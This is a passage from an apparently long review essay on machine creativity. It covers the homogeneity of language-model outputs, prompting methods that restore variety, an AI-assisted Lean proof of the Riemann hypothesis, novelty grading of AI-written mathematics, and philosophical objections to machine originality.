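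The usual creativity tests miss this problem because they score one respondent at a time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research since 2018, reports that language models beat the average person on tests of divergent thinking in most independent comparisons. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three such tests to 102 people and 22 models, and also measured how much respondents' answers differed. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer. The variability figures below are average semantic distances between two respondents' complete answers, so a higher number means more variety.

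| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variability: models | Variability: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for everyday objects | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chains of associations | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but on all three tests their answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. Some of the gap in the first row may come from the form of the answers rather than the ideas. When Wenger and Kenett counted only single-word uses, the models' variability rose to 0.708 and the people's to 0.850, so the gap was about half as large. Five versions of Meta's Llama were hardly more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that changing supplier would not give a user much more variety.

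Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model, with detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth, beginning "Empower Your Journey". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both opened a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

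In their best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How strong is the evidence?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to how Jiang and colleagues interpreted these numbers. Answers to different requests are a poor comparison because they share neither a subject nor a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score high just because they are on the same subject, even if their ideas differ.

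After this correction, pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the models were repeating themselves, though less than the first comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues caution that their random pairs show only the scale and are not a matched baseline.

Re-analysis did not support the two clusters, but the pattern it found is hardly more varied. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were both more common than the weaver (13.6%), and many other comparisons, such as a glacier, were rarer. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several comparisons. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used anything related to weaving. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 subjects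 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes the models look more repetitive than they usually are.

The evidence most lacks a comparison with people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write metaphors, but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and they found similar results when they checked their human data against data collected before chatbots were common. Their study is therefore better evidence that models' outputs resemble one another more than people's do, though only on short, formal tests.

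Similarity scores of this kind also capture little of a model's style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared answers with 25 different measures and found that current models' answers are similar in content but different in wording. Each model has its own vocabulary, layout and way of addressing the user. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike, but answers from different models did not, so the resemblance between companies' models does not seem to be steadily increasing. However, the overlap among KOMBINE's blends showed that models from that period still produced similar ideas when they had to combine unrelated things.

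### Getting the variety back

If training has only made rare answers improbable, the model may still be able to produce them. Zhang and colleagues recover them by rewording the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a range of answers is a varied list.

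One of their examples is a story that has to begin "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With the new wording, it wrote about an email from a childhood friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

On creative writing, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by the researchers' measure. People who compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed a difference:

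| | Asked for one answer | Asked for a list | Asked for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that, for factual questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all of them. The probabilities may matter more for poems and stories, where nobody can list every possibility.

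After preference training, the model whose poems fell from 45.4% to 10.8% on Zhang and colleagues' measure of variety still scored about 30% when asked for a list with probabilities. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method also gave a better balance of variety and quality than direct requests did at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. However, another language model judged the quality, so those scores have all the weaknesses described above.

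Changing only how tokens are sampled has worked less well. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less probable than the leading one and so allows a higher temperature. At a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a sign that developers need to change the training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, since it did no better than ordinary sampling in the human ratings its inventors collected.

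They then changed the request instead, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. These instructions made the answers more varied. The most common idea on each subject fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many answers became impossible to classify.

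Other attempts to prompt for creativity have had similarly limited effects. Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the highest score. Variability rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure of 0.738. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it slightly, to 0.492. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas, found that the prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar to one another. The models leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions, whatever the problem.

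Developers can also change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several such methods. DivPO selects candidate answers from a model that are good but rare, and trains the model towards them. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Changing the rewards addresses the cause more directly than prompting does, and users benefit without having to know about it.

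### Novel works and similar populations

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the dispute about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. A tool can raise novelty while lowering diversity, so a writer who finds that a model makes their stories more original and an editor who finds that the stories they receive are too alike may both be right.

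Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser provided early evidence of this in 2024. They asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with no help and others with one or several ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another.

Youngblood and colleagues describe a brainstorming study with a more extreme result. Participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. The people who worked unaided had no overlapping ideas, while 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine of the ChatGPT users, working separately, called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In Boden's terms, the name may have been new to each of them.

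In another study, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. Users may not notice this narrowing because they see only their own results. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that it happens because many people draw on the same source, and they expect that mixing different models, or mixing models with people, would reduce it.

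Experiments in which participants build on one another's work give this some support. In one, people and AI agents repeatedly chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. AI-only groups started with the most varied stories but then converged, and after several rounds mixed groups' stories were more varied. People preserved characters and plot lines from the stories they received, while the AI agents kept little, so in Campbell's terms people seem to have contributed retention. In a separate study of collective search, models working alone settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models.

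Variety can decline without AI. In four centuries of recorded Go games, the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before computers could beat professionals. The decline accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. A culture that shares its best solutions widely tends to converge on them.

*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that convergence might lead to more novelty later. When models express ideas from different fields in the same standard form, those ideas become easier to transfer and recombine. An architect in Seoul could adopt a support system from a design in Berlin because both designs use the same conventions. Ghafouri therefore predicts that diversity will fall and then recover, but only if people treat a model's answers as raw material and not as finished work. Nobody has yet observed this recovery, which also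 requires people to keep choosing carefully among outputs that are fluent and easy to accept.

Publishing provides early evidence of how AI affects writing on a large scale. According to figures that Youngblood and colleagues cite, books written with AI assistance went from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025, and the number of new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but the larger number of books included more moderately good ones, and the value readers got beyond what they paid rose by an estimated 7%. Plots still recur far more often in stories by language models than in stories by people.

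## Can recombination produce new concepts? Evidence from mathematics and research

Repeated plots make dull fiction, but a proof can settle an open question with almost entirely familiar steps. Mathematics is also a good place to look for the rarest of Boden's three kinds of creativity, which changes the rules of a field instead of searching within them. In mathematics this usually means inventing a new kind of object. Gangloff argues, using examples from the history of mathematics, that a system that only recombines existing moves can't do this however long it runs.

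### Inventions that search might never reach

In 1936 Alan Turing needed to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. He started with the clerks, then called computers, who worked through sums with a rulebook, and turned them into a mathematical object, the Turing machine. The training text of language models probably contains more descriptions of people calculating than Turing ever came across, so Gangloff doubts that the models lack the material. He thinks they lack any reason to single out calculation from the rest of that text and formalise it.

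By 1824, Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved this way. One solution of $x^5 = 2$ is the fifth root of 2, but no solution of $x^5 - x = 1$ can be written using only arithmetic and roots. A list of examples could not explain the difference, but Évariste Galois found an explanation by attaching a group to each equation. The group is the set of all rearrangements of the equation's solutions that leave the algebraic relations between them intact. Galois showed that whether a formula exists depends on a property of this group.

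Entropy came into pure mathematics from physics. In the 1950s mathematicians often couldn't tell whether two endlessly repeated random experiments were the same process in different notation. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai noticed that a version of the physicists' entropy could separate them. If the outcomes of one trial have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

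Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and drawing from three equally likely cards has 1.58, so these are different processes. An experiment with four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and so does one with five outcomes whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that processes with equal entropy are the same, so these two match even though they look different. Gangloff is more hopeful about this route than about the others. He thinks a system that could experiment in a simulated physical world might notice that some quantity stays constant and carry the idea into mathematics.

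His last example is a step towards Fermat's Last Theorem. Gerhard Frey supposed that the theorem was false and built a curve out of the hypothetical counterexample. The curve would be strange enough to contradict another conjecture, so proving enough of that conjecture would prove Fermat's theorem. Nobody searching through the curves mathematicians had already considered would have found a reason to propose this one.

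FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, search for objects of a kind that the problem specifies in advance, such as a large cap set. Gangloff calls this kind the candidate type. More computing lets a system search a candidate type more thoroughly, but in his view it doesn't add new types. He makes a similar distinction about links between fields. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a model that found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric measurements of knots by searching among quantities that mathematicians could already compute. People had to construct the theorem that explained the correlation, which required something that didn't yet exist.

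All this depends on the premise that current models are recombination engines, which Gangloff offers as a conjecture. His evidence is that nearly all the prominent results from AI systems that chose their own search targets were constructions or counterexamples of a known kind. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb rather than a general procedure. He describes his claim as a bet that he would lose if a system proposed "a new category of object" and its consequences later vindicated it. As of August 2026, he knew of no such case.

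### Human concepts are combinations too

People also build new concepts from old ones. In its modern form, a group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them, where the rule satisfies a few short conditions. Every part of that definition would have been familiar to a mathematician of Galois's time, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions decades before Galois. Gangloff concedes that every new definition is at some level built from existing primitives.

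This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, every definition ultimately reduces to a few basic constructions. A language model that samples at a positive temperature, with no limit on which tokens it may draw, gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so it could in principle write any definition short enough for it to output. He can still argue that a model may be extremely unlikely to write a fruitful new definition, and may not identify one as fruitful if it does. That could well be true, but better training or more computing could change it.

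Gangloff accepts that a system could propose definitions and keep those from which many results follow, much as FunSearch keeps good programs. He objects that someone still has to decide what the definitions should be about. But a request for a proof specifies only the statement to prove, not the objects the proof may define along the way. Galois was working on a problem that others had posed, and Turing had a hint too, because David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists required defining what a procedure is.

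The other common reply is that recombination may only need more scale to produce new concepts. Gangloff answers that this confuses a difference in kind with one of degree, but his own test for a new concept makes the difference hard to observe. He suggests that a new counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem, while a new concept is typically short and makes it possible to prove new results. Nobody can apply this test at the time of the discovery, because those results come later. Galois died in 1832, his main paper came out in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to see how useful his concept of a group was. The AI results of autumn 2026 are only a few weeks old, which is too recent for this test.

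### New results, new methods and new concepts

When people call a piece of mathematics new, they can mean that it offers a new result, a new method or a new concept. FunSearch's cap set of 512 points was a new result. A new method can prove an old result, as in 1969, when Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof of a special case of a theorem that André Weil had proved in the 1940s. Galois's group was a new concept that led to new methods and results.

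Lean can verify that a result is correct, and a literature search can usually show whether it is new. Judging a method takes much longer and requires people who understand the proof, and the value of a concept becomes clear only as others use it. The evidence about recent AI mathematics is therefore strongest for results and weakest for concepts.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

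The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number $x$ above 1 is prime with probability $1/\ln x$, independently of the others. If the hypothesis is true, the true number of primes up to $n$ differs from the expected number by no more than about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from slowly growing factors. Up to one million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is less than the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

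Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from the expected number. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. A zero off that line would allow larger differences.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

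The proof descends from Stepanov's argument, which is easiest to understand with polynomials. If a polynomial is zero at a point and so are its first two derivatives, it has a zero of multiplicity 3 there. A polynomial of degree $D$ that has a zero of multiplicity at least $M$ at each of $N$ points must satisfy

$$N \le \frac{D}{M}$$

unless it is zero everywhere. With a degree of 12 and a multiplicity of 3, for example, there can be at most four such points. Stepanov constructed a function of this kind that vanished at all the points he wanted to count, and so limited how many there could be. He was working in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It is hard to do the same with ordinary whole numbers, because one would need something like the derivative of a whole number.

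*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. He had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new, and he guided the work to a situation where they might apply. Those ideas led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such surprises, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

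His timeline begins on 6 October, with OpenAI's announcement of a determinant modelled on Stepanov's argument, and ends on 16 November. The whole project took about six weeks, and one of its starting points was itself a product of AI. The division of labour is unusual enough that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided what to do about its $1 million prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

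The mathematician Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which shows why the number of lifts matters. The proof estimates the volume that a family of functions spans, once from above and once from below. Together, the two estimates give

$$D(A - 3L) \le n(A - mR + L) + 2DI$$

Here $D$ is the dimension of the whole space of functions, and $n$, which is almost equal to $D$, is the dimension of the part that the construction covers. $A$ is a main term, $L$ and $I$ are error terms, and $m$ is the number of lifts. $R$ is a scaled measure of how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value. If one treats $n$ as equal to $D$, the main term cancels, which leaves

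$$R \le \frac{4L + 2I}{m}$$

A longer chain therefore gives a tighter bound on the primes, and about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts give the square-root accuracy that the hypothesis requires for primes up to $x$. A zero off the line would make the primes exceed this bound, so no such zero can exist.

### How new is the method?

Most of the proof's ingredients are old. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the proof's arithmetical tools as theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds of a type that goes back to Kenkichi Iwasawa, all of which mathematicians used long before language models existed. The results Liu borrows also all come from the existing literature. This detracts less from the proof's originality than it might seem, since nearly every human proof also relies on published theorems.

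*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, says that Terence Tao had expected something more exotic. In March 2026 Tao thought that solving such a problem would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the Riemann hypothesis, and predicted that people and AIs together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics, though he doesn't name any mathematicians who hold this view.

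Tao's October forecast was badly wrong, but his March view may have been right, because it offered two alternatives. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both decades old, but using a long chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity in Stepanov's argument seems to be a new connection. It looks more like building a missing link between fields, which Gangloff thinks recombination can't do, than like spotting a correlation. It also resembles what Kolmogorov and Sinai did with entropy, an existing quantity that they used in a field where nobody had used it before. If that counts as inventing a concept, it is hard to see why this new use of theta lifts is mere recombination.

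Still, Gangloff hasn't lost his bet. He asked for a case in which search alone produced the new idea, but here the analogy and the setting were chosen by a mathematician who had planned since his student days to work on this problem. Nobody has identified a new category of object in the proof either. In an early sign of reuse, Baiying Liu and the company Axiom Math separately released proofs on 29 November of an extended hypothesis for two large classes of number systems, using the same strategy of theta lifts and determinants. Those cases are closely related to the original problem, though, whereas Galois's groups turned out to be useful in a field as distant as crystallography.

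Mathematicians will need time to say more than this. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* reports that Tao also said the proof would take time to digest. A working guide by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen statements without proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37". The program AlphaGo played that move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and commentators first took it for a mistake and later admired it. In Boden's terms Move 37 was exploratory, because the rules of Go had always allowed it.

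Experts have found new ideas in AI mathematics when they have had more time to examine it or less of it to read. One example is an earlier, separate paper by a research version of Claude, also about the distribution of primes. James Maynard of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide", Scientific American reported.

### Zador's map of five proofs

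If an AI's advantage lies in joining distant fields, its proofs should draw on more of them than human proofs do. Zador tested this by mapping five proofs that exist in Lean. The two AI proofs were the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, an outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time. The three human proofs were of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Tao and three colleagues proved in 2023.

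With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. He compared the proofs on two measures. The first was the effective number of fields, which equals $N$ if a proof's steps are spread evenly over $N$ fields and is lower if they are spread unevenly. The second was the share of links between fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 effective fields and 29% of its links between fields.

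Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the whole map comes from automatic analysis of text and Lean code. He assigned the steps more roughly for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the others. Two AI proofs are also too few to separate the effect of the author from that of the problem. The Riemann hypothesis may require more fields than Carleson's theorem, whoever proves it. The length of the Lean code could also matter, since a project that includes its own background material contains more steps from more fields than one that imports it from a shared library.

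Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. He reasons that the axioms already imply every theorem, so proving one means finding a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. This comparison would support Gangloff's picture of models as search engines, but it fits poorly with Alpöge's letter, which describes a long pursuit of one analogy. By the same reasoning, human mathematicians would also resemble Deep Blue, because their proofs are paths through the same tree. Gangloff reports a more careful comparison by Timothy Gowers, who has worked with leading models and finds that they search more widely than any mathematician but are worse at judging which lines of argument to abandon.

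### New devices in OpenAI's October proofs

A single famous proof may be exceptional. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics on 372 families of problems, which gives a wider view. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of these families and looked for new devices inside the proofs, meaning objects, inequalities or ways of arguing that could be useful elsewhere. An AI system read each family's papers, usually picked out up to three devices, compared them with earlier work, and graded them:

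| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | No earlier version found, even if its parts are classical |
| New combination | Known ingredients that appear to be combined or applied in a new way |
| Incremental | A refinement or variation of a known technique |
| Unclear | Too little evidence for a verdict |

One device that received the top grade concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The same question about fractions remained open, and a natural way to attack it was to find equations that single out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's manuscript avoids this approach. It supposes that a machine could answer every such question about fractions, then alternates between trying whole-number solutions one after another and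 using the machine to run a growing series of tests. The search eventually finds a whole-number solution if there is one, and otherwise some test eventually fails. Either way the process stops with the right answer, so the machine would solve the whole-number problem, which is impossible.

Alternating between two searches is a textbook technique in the theory of computation. An arrangement of familiar parts can evidently be graded "new" if the AI reader found no precedent for it, so that grade differs only slightly from "new combination".

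The other device comes from a proof that every relevant zero of the zeta function lies within 3/8 of the critical line. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, though Aaronson notes that it already has most of the same consequences. The proof starts with a sum that counts each whole number as +1, −1 or 0 according to its prime factors, then weights the sum by patterns that depend on remainders of sixth powers. A standard transformation produces a type of sum in which Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had found a hidden symmetry. That symmetry turns the problem into one about a family of simpler, quadratic patterns, for which mathematicians already had a good enough estimate. Xie's table lists this as a combination that leans towards new. Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

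The AI repeatedly used established methods in new settings. For example, it applied a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to show that Thompson's group F, a much-studied object, lacks a property called amenability. Another pattern was rediscovery without citation, in which the AI used a device that humans had already found and the manuscript didn't mention the earlier work. Such a device isn't historically new, and it may not have been new to the model either, since the earlier work may have been in its training data.

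At least one device, a lemma, has already been useful elsewhere. OpenAI's AI had used it to show that a certain problem needs very large circuits when they have only three layers of gates. Xie reports extending the bound to circuits with any fixed number of layers from three upwards. By Gangloff's test, a short lemma that leads to further theorems is closer to a concept than a long, specialised construction.

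But Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised parts of geometry and number theory. This agrees with Gangloff's prediction but isn't strong evidence for it. People produce such theories so rarely that 38 selections of human work on famous problems might well contain none. The method was also poorly suited to finding one, because Xie asked about individual devices and chose the families for their prominent problems, which people had posed in existing terms. The novelty grades are provisional, because the AI reader didn't run a fresh literature search for every family.

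### Proving from the ground up

Concepts save work, because later proofs can cite them instead of repeating what lies beneath them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, found that language models take less advantage of this than Euclid did. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove them once each. A proof could cite definitions, common notions, postulates and earlier propositions. The researchers then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation, using Jaccard similarity:

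$$J = \frac{\text{number of items that both proofs cite}}{\text{number of items that at least one of them cites}}$$

If a human proof cites four items and a model's proof cites five, and three are the same, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and the human one. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, versus 13% of Euclid's. About half of the models' extra citations were to things the human proof relied on indirectly, through a proposition it cited.

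Much of this difference is in the level of detail. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the human route but cited more or fewer of the steps along it, and 27% took a different route. For Fable, only 7% of proofs took a different route, and for Astra 35% did. Li and colleagues also compared the models with only one human author, Euclid. Modern mathematicians who had to list every definition they used might differ from him in the same way, and perhaps from each other.

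Even so, the habit would make a model less likely to introduce reusable concepts, and it may be part of why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to read. It doesn't seem to be a fixed limit. According to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of the Riemann proof on 25 November that is about 76,000 lines long. It proves exactly the same theorems as the original in less than 1/200 of the lines.

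## What the comparison means for claims of machine originality

Even a much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies mostly on theorems that people had already proved, so a critic can object to it in the same way as to a model's poem. The usual objection runs as follows:

1. Generative models only recombine existing material.
2. Work that only recombines existing material is not original.
3. Therefore the work of generative models is not original.

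The conclusion follows only if "recombine" has the same meaning in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

In a narrow sense, recombining means rearranging pieces that stay the same, as in a paper collage. The first premise is then roughly true of small image models, which produce mosaics of image patches. But it is false of most text from language models, unless single words count as pieces, because these models mainly reuse patterns. In a broad sense, recombining includes anything a system works out from what it has learned, such as a picture halfway between two others or the inference that a surgeon who works like a butcher is incompetent. The first premise is then true almost by definition, but the second denies originality to nearly everyone.

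*Macbeth*, for example, takes its plot from Raphael Holinshed's *Chronicles* and its metre from earlier poets. The critic Roland Barthes called any text a "tissue of quotations", and Derrida said much the same about bricolage. Anyone who applies the second premise strictly must either deny that *Macbeth* is original or find something in it that Shakespeare didn't develop from existing material.

A more careful critic could reply that Shakespeare didn't only recombine, because he had also felt fear and lost a son. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The critic now claims that original work needs something besides recombination, and has to say what that is and show that models lack it.

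Defenders of machine creativity often make a similar mistake in the other direction when they argue that people and models are creative in the same way because both recombine. Recombination that produces something new isn't enough for creativity. A pack of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, so a well-shuffled pack is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, but nobody calls the pack creative. Defenders also need to show that models choose and connect their materials as people do, and the evidence for that is mixed. For example, models find valid links between random things more often than online volunteers do, but the models' answers are much more alike.

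Both arguments therefore need a further condition that distinguishes creative recombination from shuffling. Philosophers have proposed several, most of which concern the maker rather than the work.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought its output might still be valuable, and suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. But in her view the ideas would come from the people who gave it the rules.

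Alan Turing considered two readings of Lovelace's claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he had carelessly worked out what they would do. He thought people who doubted this assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once.

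Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, since dice can surprise people too. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter "Lovelace Test". A machine passes if its designers can't explain how it produced something, provided that it can repeat the process and the result didn't come from a hardware fault. This test is hard to apply to language models. Engineers can list every multiplication that led to a line of verse, but they usually can't say why the model wrote that line and not another. Whether the model passes depends on whether the list of multiplications counts as an explanation.

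Lovelace's description also fits a trained network less well than it fits Babbage's engine. In the same paper, Turing proposed that engineers might build a machine that learns, and remarked that its teacher would often know very little about what happened inside it. Nobody at Anthropic knew how to order a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who wants to keep the objection today therefore has to attribute the ideas to the people who wrote the training data, not to the programmers.

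The computer scientist Alan Blackwell takes roughly this position. According to Sarkar, Blackwell regards even a novel arrangement of training data as a replay of the human behaviour it encodes. But a poet also learns largely from other people's behaviour, so Turing's question about teaching applies here too. People don't originate much either if origination means producing something that doesn't derive from what others provided, and models sometimes do originate if it only means producing something that none of those others had thought of.

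### Purpose and responsibility

Gaut used snowflakes, which are beautiful and new but not creative, to argue that creativity requires an agent. In *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), he lists what the agent has to contribute: a relevant purpose, some understanding, some judgement, and an ability to evaluate the work. Requiring a purpose rules out lucky accidents. Someone who trips over a row of paint pots and leaves the floor looking magnificent hasn't been creative, although a painter who had planned the same floor would deserve credit for it.

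Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes apply this idea to machines in *Computer Creativity is a Matter of Agency* (2021). They connect agency with responsibility. We praise people for being creative, and praise makes sense only if the person is at least partly responsible for what they made. On this view, writing better poems would not make a language model creative unless it could also be responsible for them.

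One reply is that models already behave as if they had purposes. A model that plans a story, rejects its first ending and writes another is doing more than producing a result by accident, as someone who spills paint might. The goal came from a user, but a pope commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling, and Michelangelo still gets the credit for its design. The comparison is imperfect because Michelangelo also had aims of his own, such as his reputation, and quarrelled with the pope over them. A model's most persistent aims come from its training, and it is unclear whether they are its own in a sense that would justify praising it.

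Human creativity is also less deliberate than the purpose condition may suggest. Kekulé said the benzene ring came to him as he dozed by the fire, dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. He can't have intended the idea before he had it, but he recognised its importance and worked out its consequences on purpose. A purpose condition that allows for Kekulé must therefore apply to the work as a whole, including selection, rather than to the moment the idea arrives.

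Sarkar also reports that Blackwell denies that even a surprising, novel and valuable output could make a model creative, because this would assume that the model has beliefs, goals and desires. Blackwell draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. But Dennett used the idea in almost the opposite way, since he thought that if the strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs. Blackwell therefore needs a separate argument that models only seem to have goals. Without one, his requirement rules out creativity before anyone has examined a model's behaviour.

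### Understanding and evaluation

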